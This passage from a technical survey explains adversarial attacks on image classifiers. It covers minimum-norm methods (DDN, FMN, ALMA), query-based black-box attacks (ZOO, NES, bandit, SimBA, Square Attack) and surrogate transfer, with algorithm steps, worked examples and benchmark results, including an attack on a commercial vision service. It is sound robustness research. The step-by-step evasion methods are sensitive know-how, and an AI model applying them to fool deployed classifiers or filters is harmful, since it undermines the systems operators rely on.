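Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05 so that 100 iterations could reach even the smallest possible change, a single pixel value moving by one brightness level. After 100 successes in a row, ε would be 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 1.5 levels, which is just small enough to round to a one-level change.

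On CIFAR-10, DDN's perturbations had an average size of 0.150 after 100 iterations. The Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 0.154 after about 36,000 gradient computations, and 0.173 when Rony and colleagues limited it to 100 iterations. On MNIST, the full Carlini–Wagner attack found slightly smaller perturbations than DDN, averaging 1.40 against 1.46.

On ImageNet, however, DeepFool's perturbations had a smaller median size than DDN's, 0.27 against 0.32, although DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images. Rounding may explain part of the gap, because Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to 256 levels at every step. A perturbation of size 0.32, spread evenly over a 299-by-299-pixel image, changes each value by only about a sixth of a level.

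### The FMN algorithm

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the moving limit to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. FMN keeps track of the current perturbation δ, the limit ε and the smallest successful perturbation so far, δ*. It normally starts from δ = 0 and repeats these steps K times:

1. Compute the margin M at x + δ and its gradient g.
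2. Update the limit:
   - If M ≥ 0 and the attack has not succeeded yet, set ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + M/‖g‖_q.
   - If M ≥ 0 but an earlier iteration succeeded, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
   - If M < 0, store δ as δ* if it is the smallest success so far, and set ε to ε(1 − γ) or ‖δ*‖ₚ, whichever is smaller.
3. Move δ by a distance α against the gradient: δ ← δ − α·g/‖g‖₂.
4. Project δ so that ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, then clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

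The fraction M/‖g‖_q is the distance formula for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights and the same pairing of p and q (ℓq is called the dual norm of ℓp). The attack therefore starts with a separate estimate for each image, whereas DDN starts with ε = 1 for every image. Once the attack has succeeded, the right limit is probably close to the current one, so small percentage changes are enough. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a variant that starts with ε at infinity, so no limit restricts early exploration.

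Both γ and α shrink during the run on a cosine schedule. For γ it is

γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(kπ/K)),

which falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end.

The projection is the main part of FMN that depends on the norm. The table applies it to the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0).

| Norm | Projection | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | clip each component to ±ε | 0.35 | (0.3, −0.35, 0) |
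| ℓ2 | scale the whole perturbation down to length ε | 0.25 | (0.15, −0.2, 0) |
| ℓ1 | reduce all absolute values by the same amount, stopping at zero | 0.5 | (0.2, −0.3, 0) |
| ℓ0 | keep the ε largest components and set the rest to zero | 1 | (0, −0.4, 0) |

FMN leaves a perturbation unchanged if it is already within the limit, whereas DDN always rescales it to exactly ε, which Pintor and colleagues considered a problem for other norms. FMN also replaces DDN's cross-entropy loss with the margin. It can optionally start from an image of another class, after a ten-step binary search finds a point near the boundary on the line between the two images.

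### Seven iterations by hand

The linear example shows how these rules work together in an ℓ∞ attack without pixel limits. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so ‖g‖₂ = 5 and the dual norm ‖g‖₁ = 7. To keep the arithmetic short, α stays at 1, and γ is 0.1 in the third iteration and halves after that.

| Iteration | New limit ε | Perturbation after projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 5/7 = 0.714 | (−0.600, −0.714) | 0.343 |
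| 2 | 0.714 + 0.343/7 = 0.763 | (−0.763, −0.763) | −0.343 |
| 3 | 0.763 × 0.9 = 0.687 | (−0.687, −0.687) | 0.191 |
| 4 | 0.687 × 1.05 = 0.721 | (−0.721, −0.721) | −0.049 |
| 5 | 0.721 × 0.975 = 0.703 | (−0.703, −0.703) | 0.077 |
| 6 | 0.703 × 1.0125 = 0.712 | (−0.712, −0.712) | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.712 × 1.00625 = 0.716 | (−0.716, −0.716) | −0.015 |

The first limit equals the true minimum, 5/7, because the classifier is linear, but the first perturbation still fails. The step goes to (−0.6, −0.8), and clipping shortens only the second component. The second iteration lengthens the first component, and the attack succeeds. From then on, the limit moves back and forth around 5/7 in ever smaller steps. The last successful perturbation is only 0.3% larger than the minimum.

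The same example shows why exact rescaling, as in DDN, suits ℓ2 better than ℓ∞. If the attack rescaled the perturbation instead of clipping it, the perturbation would stay on the line through the origin and (−0.6, −0.8) and cross the boundary at that second point. Its ℓ∞ size there is 0.8, 12% above the minimum.

### Why fixed-length and shrinking steps help

DDN and FMN both divide the gradient by its length, so α alone sets the step length. This matters most with cross-entropy, which DDN uses. If the linear example is a two-class problem, the cross-entropy gradient is the weight vector times the probability of the wrong class. That probability rises from 0.0067 at the start to 0.5 on the boundary, so the gradient grows 75-fold. If each step were a fixed multiple of the raw gradient, an attack that takes steps of a suitable size near the boundary would barely move at first.

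The margin's gradient does not vanish in this way, but its length still varies between images and networks. Normalising it lets one value of α work for many of them. However, a normalised gradient does not get shorter as the attack approaches a solution, so the schedule has to shorten the steps by reducing α. If α stayed large, the attack would keep jumping past the best point on a curved boundary.

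A shrinking γ makes the final limit more precise. If γ stayed at 0.1 in the linear example, a success followed by a failure would multiply ε by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. ε would still fall by 1% every two iterations, but after 14 iterations the best perturbation would have size 0.719, slightly larger than the 0.716 that the shrinking schedule reaches after seven. DDN relies on this slow decrease, with a constant γ of 0.05 that lowers the limit by 0.25% every two iterations.

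Continuing after the first success also helps on curved boundaries. In the example where DeepFool stopped near (1, 0), the margin was 1 − δ₁ − δ₁δ₂ and the true minimum had size 0.82. Suppose FMN starts from DeepFool's final point, (1.02, 0), with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05. The gradient there points partly sideways, so each step turns the perturbation towards a closer part of the boundary while the limit shrinks. The next four iterations all succeed and reduce the size from 1.02 to 0.83.

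According to Pintor and colleagues, FMN converges to a local optimum, where the gradients of the margin and of the perturbation's size point in opposite directions. A different part of the boundary may be closer to the original input.

### The 2021 experiments

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Of the four MNIST networks, one was undefended, two were trained on adversarial examples and one was trained for provable robustness. The three CIFAR-10 networks were robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. FMN ran for 1,000 iterations, with γ starting at 0.05 or 0.3 and ending at 0.0001. Its first steps had to be much longer under ℓ∞ than under the other norms, because a step of ℓ2 length 1 spread over thousands of pixel values barely changes any one of them.

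Pintor and colleagues compared the Fast Minimum-Norm attack with several others, including DDN, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and two attacks that move along the decision boundary: the Brendel–Bethge attack (BB), which needs a misclassified image to start from, and the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB). In one comparison, they ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the best result. In the other, they chose one setting for all the images. The table gives median perturbation sizes for the CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues, which was trained on ℓ∞ attacks.

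| Norm | FMN, best per image | Best rival | FMN, one setting | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 8 | 8 (BB) | 11 | 28 (BB) |
| ℓ1 | 3.04 | 3.75 (BB) | 4.28 | 7.02 (BB) |
| ℓ2 | 0.61 | 0.63 (BB) | 0.67 | 0.66 (DDN) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.032 | 0.032 (BB) | 0.034 | 0.038 (FAB) |

FMN's advantage was largest in ℓ1, and in ℓ0 when all images shared one setting. In ℓ2 and ℓ∞ the best attacks were nearly equal. The differences were much greater on the provably robust MNIST network, where the median ℓ1 perturbation size was 1.96 for FMN, 5.44 for BB and 109.4 for FAB. Running only FAB would have overestimated the network's ℓ1 robustness more than fiftyfold. But on the same network DDN beat FMN in ℓ2, with 0.79 against 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean images hinder FMN's first steps.

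Pintor and colleagues also counted how many queries each attack needed to come within 10% of the result it reached after 1,000 queries. They counted only forward passes, so each FMN iteration is one query here, or two if backward passes are included. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, FMN took 48 queries in ℓ1, FAB 124 and BB 674. In ℓ2, DDN took 13 and FMN 28. They write that FMN rarely needs more than 100 steps, but it needed more in 13 of their 56 tests, mostly on two of the robust MNIST networks.

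Another test compared FMN with PGD at fixed budgets on two ordinary ImageNet networks. FMN had the higher success rate in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. In ℓ2 on ResNet-18, for example, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of the images and PGD on 61.7%. However, the budgets were tiny. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness level, which is too small a change for an 8-bit image to store.

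In later tests, FMN sometimes failed to find an adversarial example when run for few iterations. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* reports that on four MNIST networks, the ℓ2 version of FMN succeeded on about 71% of images in 100 iterations and 96% in 1,000. DDN succeeded on more than 98% in 100 iterations. On CIFAR-10, FMN succeeded on at least 99.8% of images with either number of iterations.

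### Moving the penalty weight instead

PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent), the attack of Matyasko and Chau, uses a penalty weight instead of a size limit. It changes the weight after every step, raising the weight on misclassification while the classifier is still right and lowering it once the classifier errs. They describe this as a game between one player who chooses the perturbation and another who sets the penalty for failing to cause an error. Each step follows the gradient of the classification loss alone, then applies a separate "proximal" operation that shrinks the perturbation according to the chosen norm. In ℓ1 this operation reduces every absolute value by the same amount, stopping at zero, and in ℓ0 it removes small components. The attack never needs the gradient of the norm, which is unhelpful in ℓ∞ and zero almost everywhere in ℓ0. Matyasko and Chau tested PDPGD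 on three datasets and four norms, with 500 iterations and up to 100 random restarts. It produced the lowest average robust accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations, and PGD produced the lowest in the other, ℓ∞ on a reduced version of ImageNet. The comparison did not include FMN.

ALMA, the attack from *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, updates its penalty weight with a formula that depends on how far the image is from being misclassified, as measured by a version of DLR. The raw formula makes the weight spike, which enlarges the perturbation, so ALMA averages each new weight with earlier ones. On one MNIST image, this reduced the final ℓ2 size from 2.13 to 1.71. The step size stays constant until the first success, then decays to a hundredth of its initial value. Since ALMA needs no projection onto a size limit, it also works with measures of visual difference that have no simple projection,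 such as the colour-difference formula CIEDE2000. On CIFAR-10, its median ℓ2 size after 1,000 iterations was 0.38, the same as APGD's with a binary search, with about a fifth of the passes. It did less well in ℓ1 on ImageNet, where its median was 12.10 against FMN's 7.58, though FMN failed on about 6% of the images and ALMA on none.

### APGD with a moving limit

Scionis and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2026 in APGD-min, which finds small perturbations in a single run of APGD. It sets the first limit from the margin and the dual norm of the gradient, as FMN does. After a success, it shrinks the limit towards the size of the best perturbation, and after a failure, it expands the limit. The size of these changes decays on a cosine schedule. APGD-min keeps APGD's projected steps and its checkpoints, where it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example.

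APGD-min also multiplies the step size by the same factor as the limit whenever the limit changes, because a step that suits a limit of 1 is far too long for a limit of 0.1. The ℓ1 version keeps APGD's features specific to that norm, including steps that change only some of the pixels and an exact projection that enforces the size limit and the pixel range together. When Scionis and colleagues used their algorithm to divide 12,000 queries among the available ℓ1 attacks, it allocated 9,000 to APGD-min and 300 to FMN.

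## The NES attack: estimating the gradient from scores

A score-based attacker cannot run backpropagation, but can estimate the gradient by measuring how the scores change after small changes to the input. According to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), this is one of two common approaches to score-based attacks. The other is random search, which does not estimate a gradient.

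### ZOO: one pixel value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built a black-box version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. (ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives.) They estimated the derivative of the loss f with respect to pixel value i from two queries:

[f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ changes only that value and h is 0.0001.

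The Carlini–Wagner penalty depends on the margin, but many image-recognition services return probabilities. Chen and colleagues therefore used log-probabilities. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the softmax's common divisor and recovers the margin, apart from rounding.

A full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries, at two queries per value. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, uses images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO instead picks 128 values at random in each iteration, measures their derivatives with 256 queries, and updates only those values. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues also restricted the perturbation to a 32-by-32 grid that they enlarged to full size, which left 3,072 values to optimise.

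ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet images, using up to 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, per image. Its average ℓ2 perturbation was 1.20. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on all 150 images with an average of 0.37. The coarse grid probably explains much of this gap, since it excludes most of the perturbations available to the white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, where ZOO used no such grid, both attacks always succeeded, with an average of 0.20 for ZOO and 0.18 for Carlini–Wagner.

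Targeted attacks on ImageNet take far more queries. Chen and colleagues picked a photograph of a bagel that had resisted their untargeted attack and tried to get it classified as a grand piano. ZOO first succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries.

### NES: random directions in pairs

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured the loss along random directions that change every pixel value at once. They used natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that optimises the average of a function over a cloud of random points around the current one. The gradient of this average can be estimated from function values alone. For a loss L, each step of the attack works as follows:

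1. Draw m random directions u₁, …, u_m, each with d independent values from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each direction, query the model at x + σuᵢ and x − σuᵢ, where σ is small (0.001 in their experiments).
3. Weight each direction by the difference between the two losses and average the results:

   g = (1/2mσ) · Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ.

4. Take an ℓ∞ PGD step with g in place of the true gradient.

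In the linear example with gradient (3, 4), suppose the attacker draws the directions (1, 0.5) and (1, −1). Along (1, 0.5) the margin rises by 3 + 2 = 5 per unit, so this direction gets weight 5. Along (1, −1) it changes by 3 − 4 = −1, so this direction gets weight −1, which reverses it. The average of the weighted directions is ½[(5, 2.5) + (−1, 1)] = (2, 1.75). The cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is 0.98, where 1 would mean they point the same way.

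Pairing the queries makes the estimate much less noisy. If the attacker queried only x + σuᵢ and used the whole loss as the weight, the estimate would still be right on average, but its variance would grow without bound as σ shrinks, as Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. Taking the difference cancels the part of the loss that both points share and the effect of curvature along the direction, which raises or lowers both losses equally.

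### How accurate the estimate is

Suppose the loss is linear near the image, with a gradient a of length 1. Each pair of queries then gives the exact slope a·uᵢ, and the estimate is

g = (1/m) · Σ (a·uᵢ)·uᵢ.

On average g equals a, so its component along the true gradient averages 1. The rest of g is error, and its size follows from the average squared length of g. Expanding the square gives m terms of the form (a·uᵢ)²‖uᵢ‖², each of which averages d + 2 by an identity that Berahas and colleagues derive. It also gives m(m − 1) cross terms, which average 1 each. Therefore

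average of ‖g‖² = [m(d + 2) + m(m − 1)] / m² = (m + d + 1)/m.

The cosine is the component along a divided by the length of g, or approximately

√(m/(m + d + 1)).

| Pairs m | Queries | Cosine for CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | Cosine for Inception-v3 (d = 268,203) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.043 |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 0.71 | 0.11 |

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) proves almost the same result for random directions of fixed length, with d − 1 in place of d + 1.

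For a CIFAR-10 image, 6,144 queries are enough to measure every derivative in the gradient separately. With the same number, NES reaches a cosine similarity of only 0.71 between its estimate and the true gradient. Random directions overlap, so some queries repeat earlier measurements. Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions offer no advantage to standard optimisation methods, which need accurate gradients.

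When m is much smaller than d, however, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so their overlap has little effect on the estimate. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) proved that NES then does almost as well as least squares, which is in a precise sense the best estimator for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient.

### Why a poor estimate is enough

When the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.13, an ℓ2 perturbation along the estimate has to be about eight times the minimum length to fool a linear classifier, compared with typically about 55 times for a single random direction.

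The errors also partly cancel over several steps. Each estimate has the same average component along the true gradient, but its error points in a new random direction. If the gradient stays the same for 20 steps of 50 pairs each, the sum of the estimates is about as accurate as one estimate from 1,000 pairs. The cosine with the true gradient rises to 0.50, and the perturbation needs to be only twice the minimum length. On a real network the gradient changes between steps, so the gain is smaller.

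Fixed-budget attacks can tolerate this waste because the budget is often many times larger than the minimum. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested how accurate a single step must be on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. They gave a random 20% of the pixel values the correct sign and the rest random signs, so about 60% of the signs were correct. The step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

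Under ℓ∞, random directions also have a large advantage over measuring one pixel value at a time. Suppose an attacker on Inception-v3 wants a tenth of the margin reduction that the exact gradient's signs would give. Measuring pixel values separately, the attacker needs about a tenth of them, or 26,820. With NES, the attacker needs an estimate whose cosine with the gradient is about 0.1 (assuming that the gradient's values are roughly normally distributed), which takes only about 2,700 directions. Each random direction gives a little information about every pixel, and under ℓ∞ the attacker can use all of it, because moving one pixel by ε doesn't limit how far the others can move. Under ℓ2 this advantage disappears, because m separate derivatives give a typical cosine of √(m/d), almost the same as m random directions.

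### The ImageNet experiments

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception-v3 network on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a random target class for each image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They describe each gradient estimate as using 50 queries, or 25 pairs, although their pseudocode implies 50 pairs. With 25 pairs, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be about 0.01 for a linear loss, and the median attack would take 231 steps.

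NES reportedly needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. The comparison is rough, because ZOO minimises the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, while NES stops at the first success within an ℓ∞ budget. One commercial image filter charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, so the median attack would have cost about $28 and a million-query attack $2,400.

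The attack needed more queries when the attacker could see less of the model's output. In one test, the attacker saw only the top class and its probability, and so could not see the target class's probability unless that class was already on top. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues therefore started from a photograph of the target class and alternated between moving it towards the original image and using NES steps to keep the target class on top. This succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. When the attacker saw only the predicted label, they replaced the score with the share of slightly perturbed copies that were classified as the target. This succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

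"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" also describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned confidence scores for a varying list of labels. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attack made the service label a photograph of skiers as a dog.

### What prior knowledge saves

NES is close to optimal only for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found two regularities that an attacker can use. The gradients at successive steps of an NES attack had a cosine of about 0.9, so the previous estimate is a good starting point for the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar derivatives, so an attacker can estimate one value for each tile of k by k pixels, which divides d by k². When m is much smaller than d, this multiplies the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient by about k,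 ignoring the detail lost within each tile.

Their bandit attack uses both regularities. (In a bandit problem, a player learns only the result of the action they chose.) The attack keeps a running estimate v of the gradient. At each step it draws a random direction u, uses two queries to find out whether adding or subtracting a little of u would improve v, and adjusts v. Then it moves the image along v. Each step needs two queries instead of 50 because v retains information from earlier queries.

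They compared untargeted versions of the attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, using Inception-v3 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Average queries, ℓ∞ | Failures, ℓ∞ | Average queries, ℓ2 | Failures, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandit, without tiles | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| Bandit, with tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

These averages include only successful attacks, which makes the bandit attack look worse because its average includes harder images on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack with tiles averaged 703 queries under ℓ∞ and 999 under ℓ2.

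AutoZOOM reduces the number of dimensions by searching in the compressed space learned by an autoencoder. It cut ZOO's queries by 93%, according to *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026). Newer methods, including the one in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), still use NES and the bandit attack as components.

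### Borrowing the gradient from a surrogate

A surrogate model for the same task can provide a gradient without any queries to the target. Its gradient need not match the target's closely to be useful. Cheng and colleagues derived the best way to combine a surrogate's gradient with random directions, given the cosine between the two models' gradients. For Inception-v3 and 50 random directions, their formula gives the random directions no weight once this cosine exceeds about 0.02. An estimate from the 50 directions alone would have a cosine of only 0.014 with the target's gradient.

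In their attack, the random directions are biased towards the surrogate's gradient, and the attack uses a few extra queries to estimate how strong the bias should be. With another ImageNet network as the surrogate, the version with tiles averaged 649 queries on Inception-v3 under ℓ2, compared with 874 for the bandit attack and 1,718 for NES. It also had the highest success rate of the three, at 99.1%. The surrogate helped most at the beginning, since its gradient matched the target's less well as the attack went on. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 59 black-box attacks in *BlackboxBench* and also found that score-based attacks using a surrogate used queries most efficiently. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) extends the idea to label-only attacks.

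A simpler option is to run the whole attack on the surrogate. An adversarial example made this way is said to transfer if it also fools the target. Relying on transfer is less reliable than querying the target throughout. Chen and colleagues trained a surrogate to imitate a CIFAR-10 network, and Carlini–Wagner examples made on the surrogate fooled the target only 25.3% of the time, whereas ZOO, which queries the target, always succeeded.

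Minimal-norm attacks transfer especially badly because they stop just across the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is usually somewhere else. Fixed-budget attacks go further past the boundary and transfer more often, but with larger perturbations than necessary. Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025), in *HORNET*, used a few queries to the target to find a small budget that still transfers:

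1. Run a fixed-budget attack such as PGD on the surrogate with a small ε, and submit the result to the target.
2. If the target still classifies the image correctly, double ε and try again.
3. After the first success, use a binary search to reduce ε, with a new attack on the surrogate each time.

The search uses at most 20 queries and needs only the predicted label. All the gradient computations take place on the surrogate.

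Wu and colleagues used an undefended CIFAR-10 network as the surrogate and four defended networks as targets. Under ℓ∞, HORNET with PGD succeeded on an average of 98.1% of images. An earlier method, which tries budgets from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.02, averaged 75.2%. Six minimal-norm attacks, including FMN and Carlini–Wagner, did not exceed 6% on any target.

The 98.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because HORNET could raise ε as far as 1, which allows any change to the image. The perturbation sizes matter more, but some reported sizes are hard to believe. For one target, the median was 0.004 with HORNET and 0.02 with the earlier method, which is plausible because 0.02 is the smallest nonzero budget the earlier method tries. For another target, the medians were 0.005 and 0.24. If a budget of 0.005 were enough for half the images, the earlier method should have succeeded on most of that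 half at 0.02, since it used the same attack and surrogate.

More surrogates help against difficult targets. One target network is designed to remove adversarial perturbations from its input before classifying it. HORNET with APGD succeeded against this network on 53.9% of images with the single surrogate, and on 98.4% when Wu and colleagues attacked all the other networks and kept the smallest perturbation that transferred. But running a separate search for each surrogate would multiply the number of queries. Wu and colleagues also warn that transfer may suffer if the attacker's models are too similar to one another or too different from the target.

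## Square Attack: random search on scores

Attacks that estimate gradients, such as NES, use many queries to find a direction before each change to the image. Random search instead changes the image at random, queries the model once or twice, and keeps the change if the scores move toward misclassification.

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, reduced this idea to an attack called SimBA. The attacker fixes a set of perpendicular directions, such as one per pixel value. SimBA picks an unused direction at random and adds a step of length 0.2 along it. If the true class's probability falls, SimBA keeps the step. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it drops the direction. Each update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the steps are perpendicular, T of them produce an ℓ2 perturbation no larger than 0.2√T. On an ImageNet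 ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries, compared with 85.4% and 28,174 queries for NES. A version of SimBA that uses smooth wave patterns instead of single pixel values averaged 1,283 queries.

### One square at a time

SimBA never reuses a direction, so it cannot undo a step that later turns out to be a mistake. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, which appeared at a conference in 2020, let later changes overwrite earlier ones. Their ℓ∞ attack works as follows:

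1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe shifts its red, green and blue values by +ε or −ε, with a random sign for each colour.
2. Take the side length of the next square from a fixed schedule, and pick a random position where the square fits inside the image.
3. Pick a random sign for each of the three colours, and set the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε accordingly. Clip the pixels to their valid range.
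4. Query the model. Keep the square if the margin is lower than before, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

To illustrate the search, suppose a linear classifier with weights (3, 2, −1, −2) takes a row of four grey pixels as input. The original margin is 5, and ε is 1. The "squares" are two pixels wide, and we ignore the limits on pixel values.

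| Query | Proposal | Perturbation | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random stripes | (+1, −1, +1, −1) | 7 | starting point |
| 2 | pixels 1–2 to −1 | (−1, −1, +1, −1) | 1 | keep |
| 3 | pixels 2–3 to +1 | (−1, +1, +1, −1) | 5 | discard |
| 4 | pixels 3–4 to +1 | (−1, −1, +1, +1) | −3 | keep and stop |

The stripes happened to make things worse here, but four queries still produced the best perturbation within the budget.

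The squares shrink as the attack goes on, much as a gradient attack shortens its steps. On ImageNet, the first squares cover 5% of the image, or 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 picture. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the schedule halves this area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. The squares are 25 pixels wide after 50 iterations, 13 after 1,000 and 3 after 8,000. For a different query limit, these iteration counts scale in proportion.

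### Staying at the edge of the budget

Every candidate changes each pixel value by the full ε, except where the pixel limits prevent it, so the attacker chooses only a sign for each value and doesn't need a step size. FGSM perturbations have the same form, which is optimal against a linear classifier, and Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful ℓ∞ perturbations of real networks usually have it too.

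Under ℓ2, all pixels share a single budget, so a larger change in one place requires a smaller change elsewhere. The ℓ2 version picks two random square windows, erases the perturbation in the first and uses the freed budget in the second. If the perturbations in the two windows have lengths 0.6 and 0.8, the one in the second window can grow to √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The second window also receives any budget lost to clipping. Its new perturbation combines the existing one with a pattern that has two peaks of opposite sign and fades away from them. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this pattern because ℓ2 perturbations tend to concentrate on a few parts of an image. The attack starts from a 5-by-5 grid of such patterns instead of stripes.

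### Why squares

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum over a patch of pixels, such as 3 by 3. A perturbation can change a filter's output most when it covers the whole patch. If the attacker changes 36 pixels, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete 3-by-3 patches, a 4-by-9 rectangle contains 14, and a 3-by-12 strip contains 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square, or the shape closest to a square, always contains the most patches.

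This argument concerns the largest possible change in a filter's output, which occurs only if the signs of the perturbation match the signs of the filter's weights. A square of uniform colour often won't match them. A filter whose weights sum to zero, such as an edge detector, doesn't respond to the inside of the square.

The ablation study is better evidence. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05 and changed one design choice at a time. Every version succeeded on all the images.

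| Changed region | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered pixels | independent | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered pixels | one per colour | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | independent | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| rectangle | one per colour | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per colour | random | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per colour | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Most of the gain comes from changing neighbouring pixels together and in the same direction. The exact shape matters less, since rectangles of random proportions need only about a quarter more queries than squares. Uniform colour helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives, which the bandit attack also exploits with its tiles. If all the derivatives in a square of side h are equal, a uniform square changes the margin in proportion to h², whereas changes with independent signs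 mostly cancel, leaving a total proportional to h.

### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also analysed when random search must make progress. They considered a smooth loss g and random updates δ that average zero and satisfy two conditions for a step size γₜ:

average of ‖δ‖₂² ≤ γₜ²·C, and average of |δ·v| ≥ γₜ·C′·‖v‖₂ for every direction v.

The first condition limits the length of the updates. The second ensures that the proposals can detect a slope in any direction. With γₜ = γ/√T for a run of T steps, the smallest expected gradient length along the way is at most

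(2 / (γC′√T)) · (expected fall in g + γ²CL/2),

where L measures how quickly the gradient of g can change. The search therefore approaches a point where the loss is flat, and four times as many queries halve the bound. That point need not be an adversarial example.

The proof does not apply to Square Attack's own proposals, because uniform squares violate the second condition. If the derivatives alternate in sign like a checkerboard, the two positive and two negative effects of a uniform 2-by-2 square cancel, leaving no slope for the search to follow. The conditions hold for squares with an independent sign for each pixel value, but that version took about twice as many queries in the ablation study. The analysis also leaves out the size limit and assumes a smooth network, which excludes ReLUs. The proof gives some reason to expect random search to work, but the speed of the actual attack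 depends on a regularity of image networks that the theorem doesn't use.

### Which score to lower

SimBA lowers the probability of the true class, while Square Attack lowers the margin between the true class and its strongest rival, so raising the rival also helps. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) compared the margin with a cross-entropy loss that depends only on the true class's probability. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Square Attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with the margin and 85.0% with cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the probability taken from the true class can spread over the 999 other classes without any of them overtaking it.

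Tariolle and Yger then ran the cross-entropy version briefly, picked the wrong class with the highest score, and targeted it for the rest of the attack. This raised that version's success rate to 98.0% but did not help the margin version. The same change raised SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 from 43% to 70%. Choosing the target at random reduced SimBA's rate to 14%, so fixing a target helps only if the class is plausible. On two networks trained on adversarial examples, choosing a target early made no significant difference.

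The margin loss works less well for targeted attacks. It compares the target class with the highest-scoring other class, which keeps changing, and Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that successive changes to the image cancel each other out. They used cross-entropy on the target class instead.

### The ImageNet results of 2020

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with the leading score-based attacks of the time on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient, in blocks that it gradually refines. They used the wave-pattern version of SimBA. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

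| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
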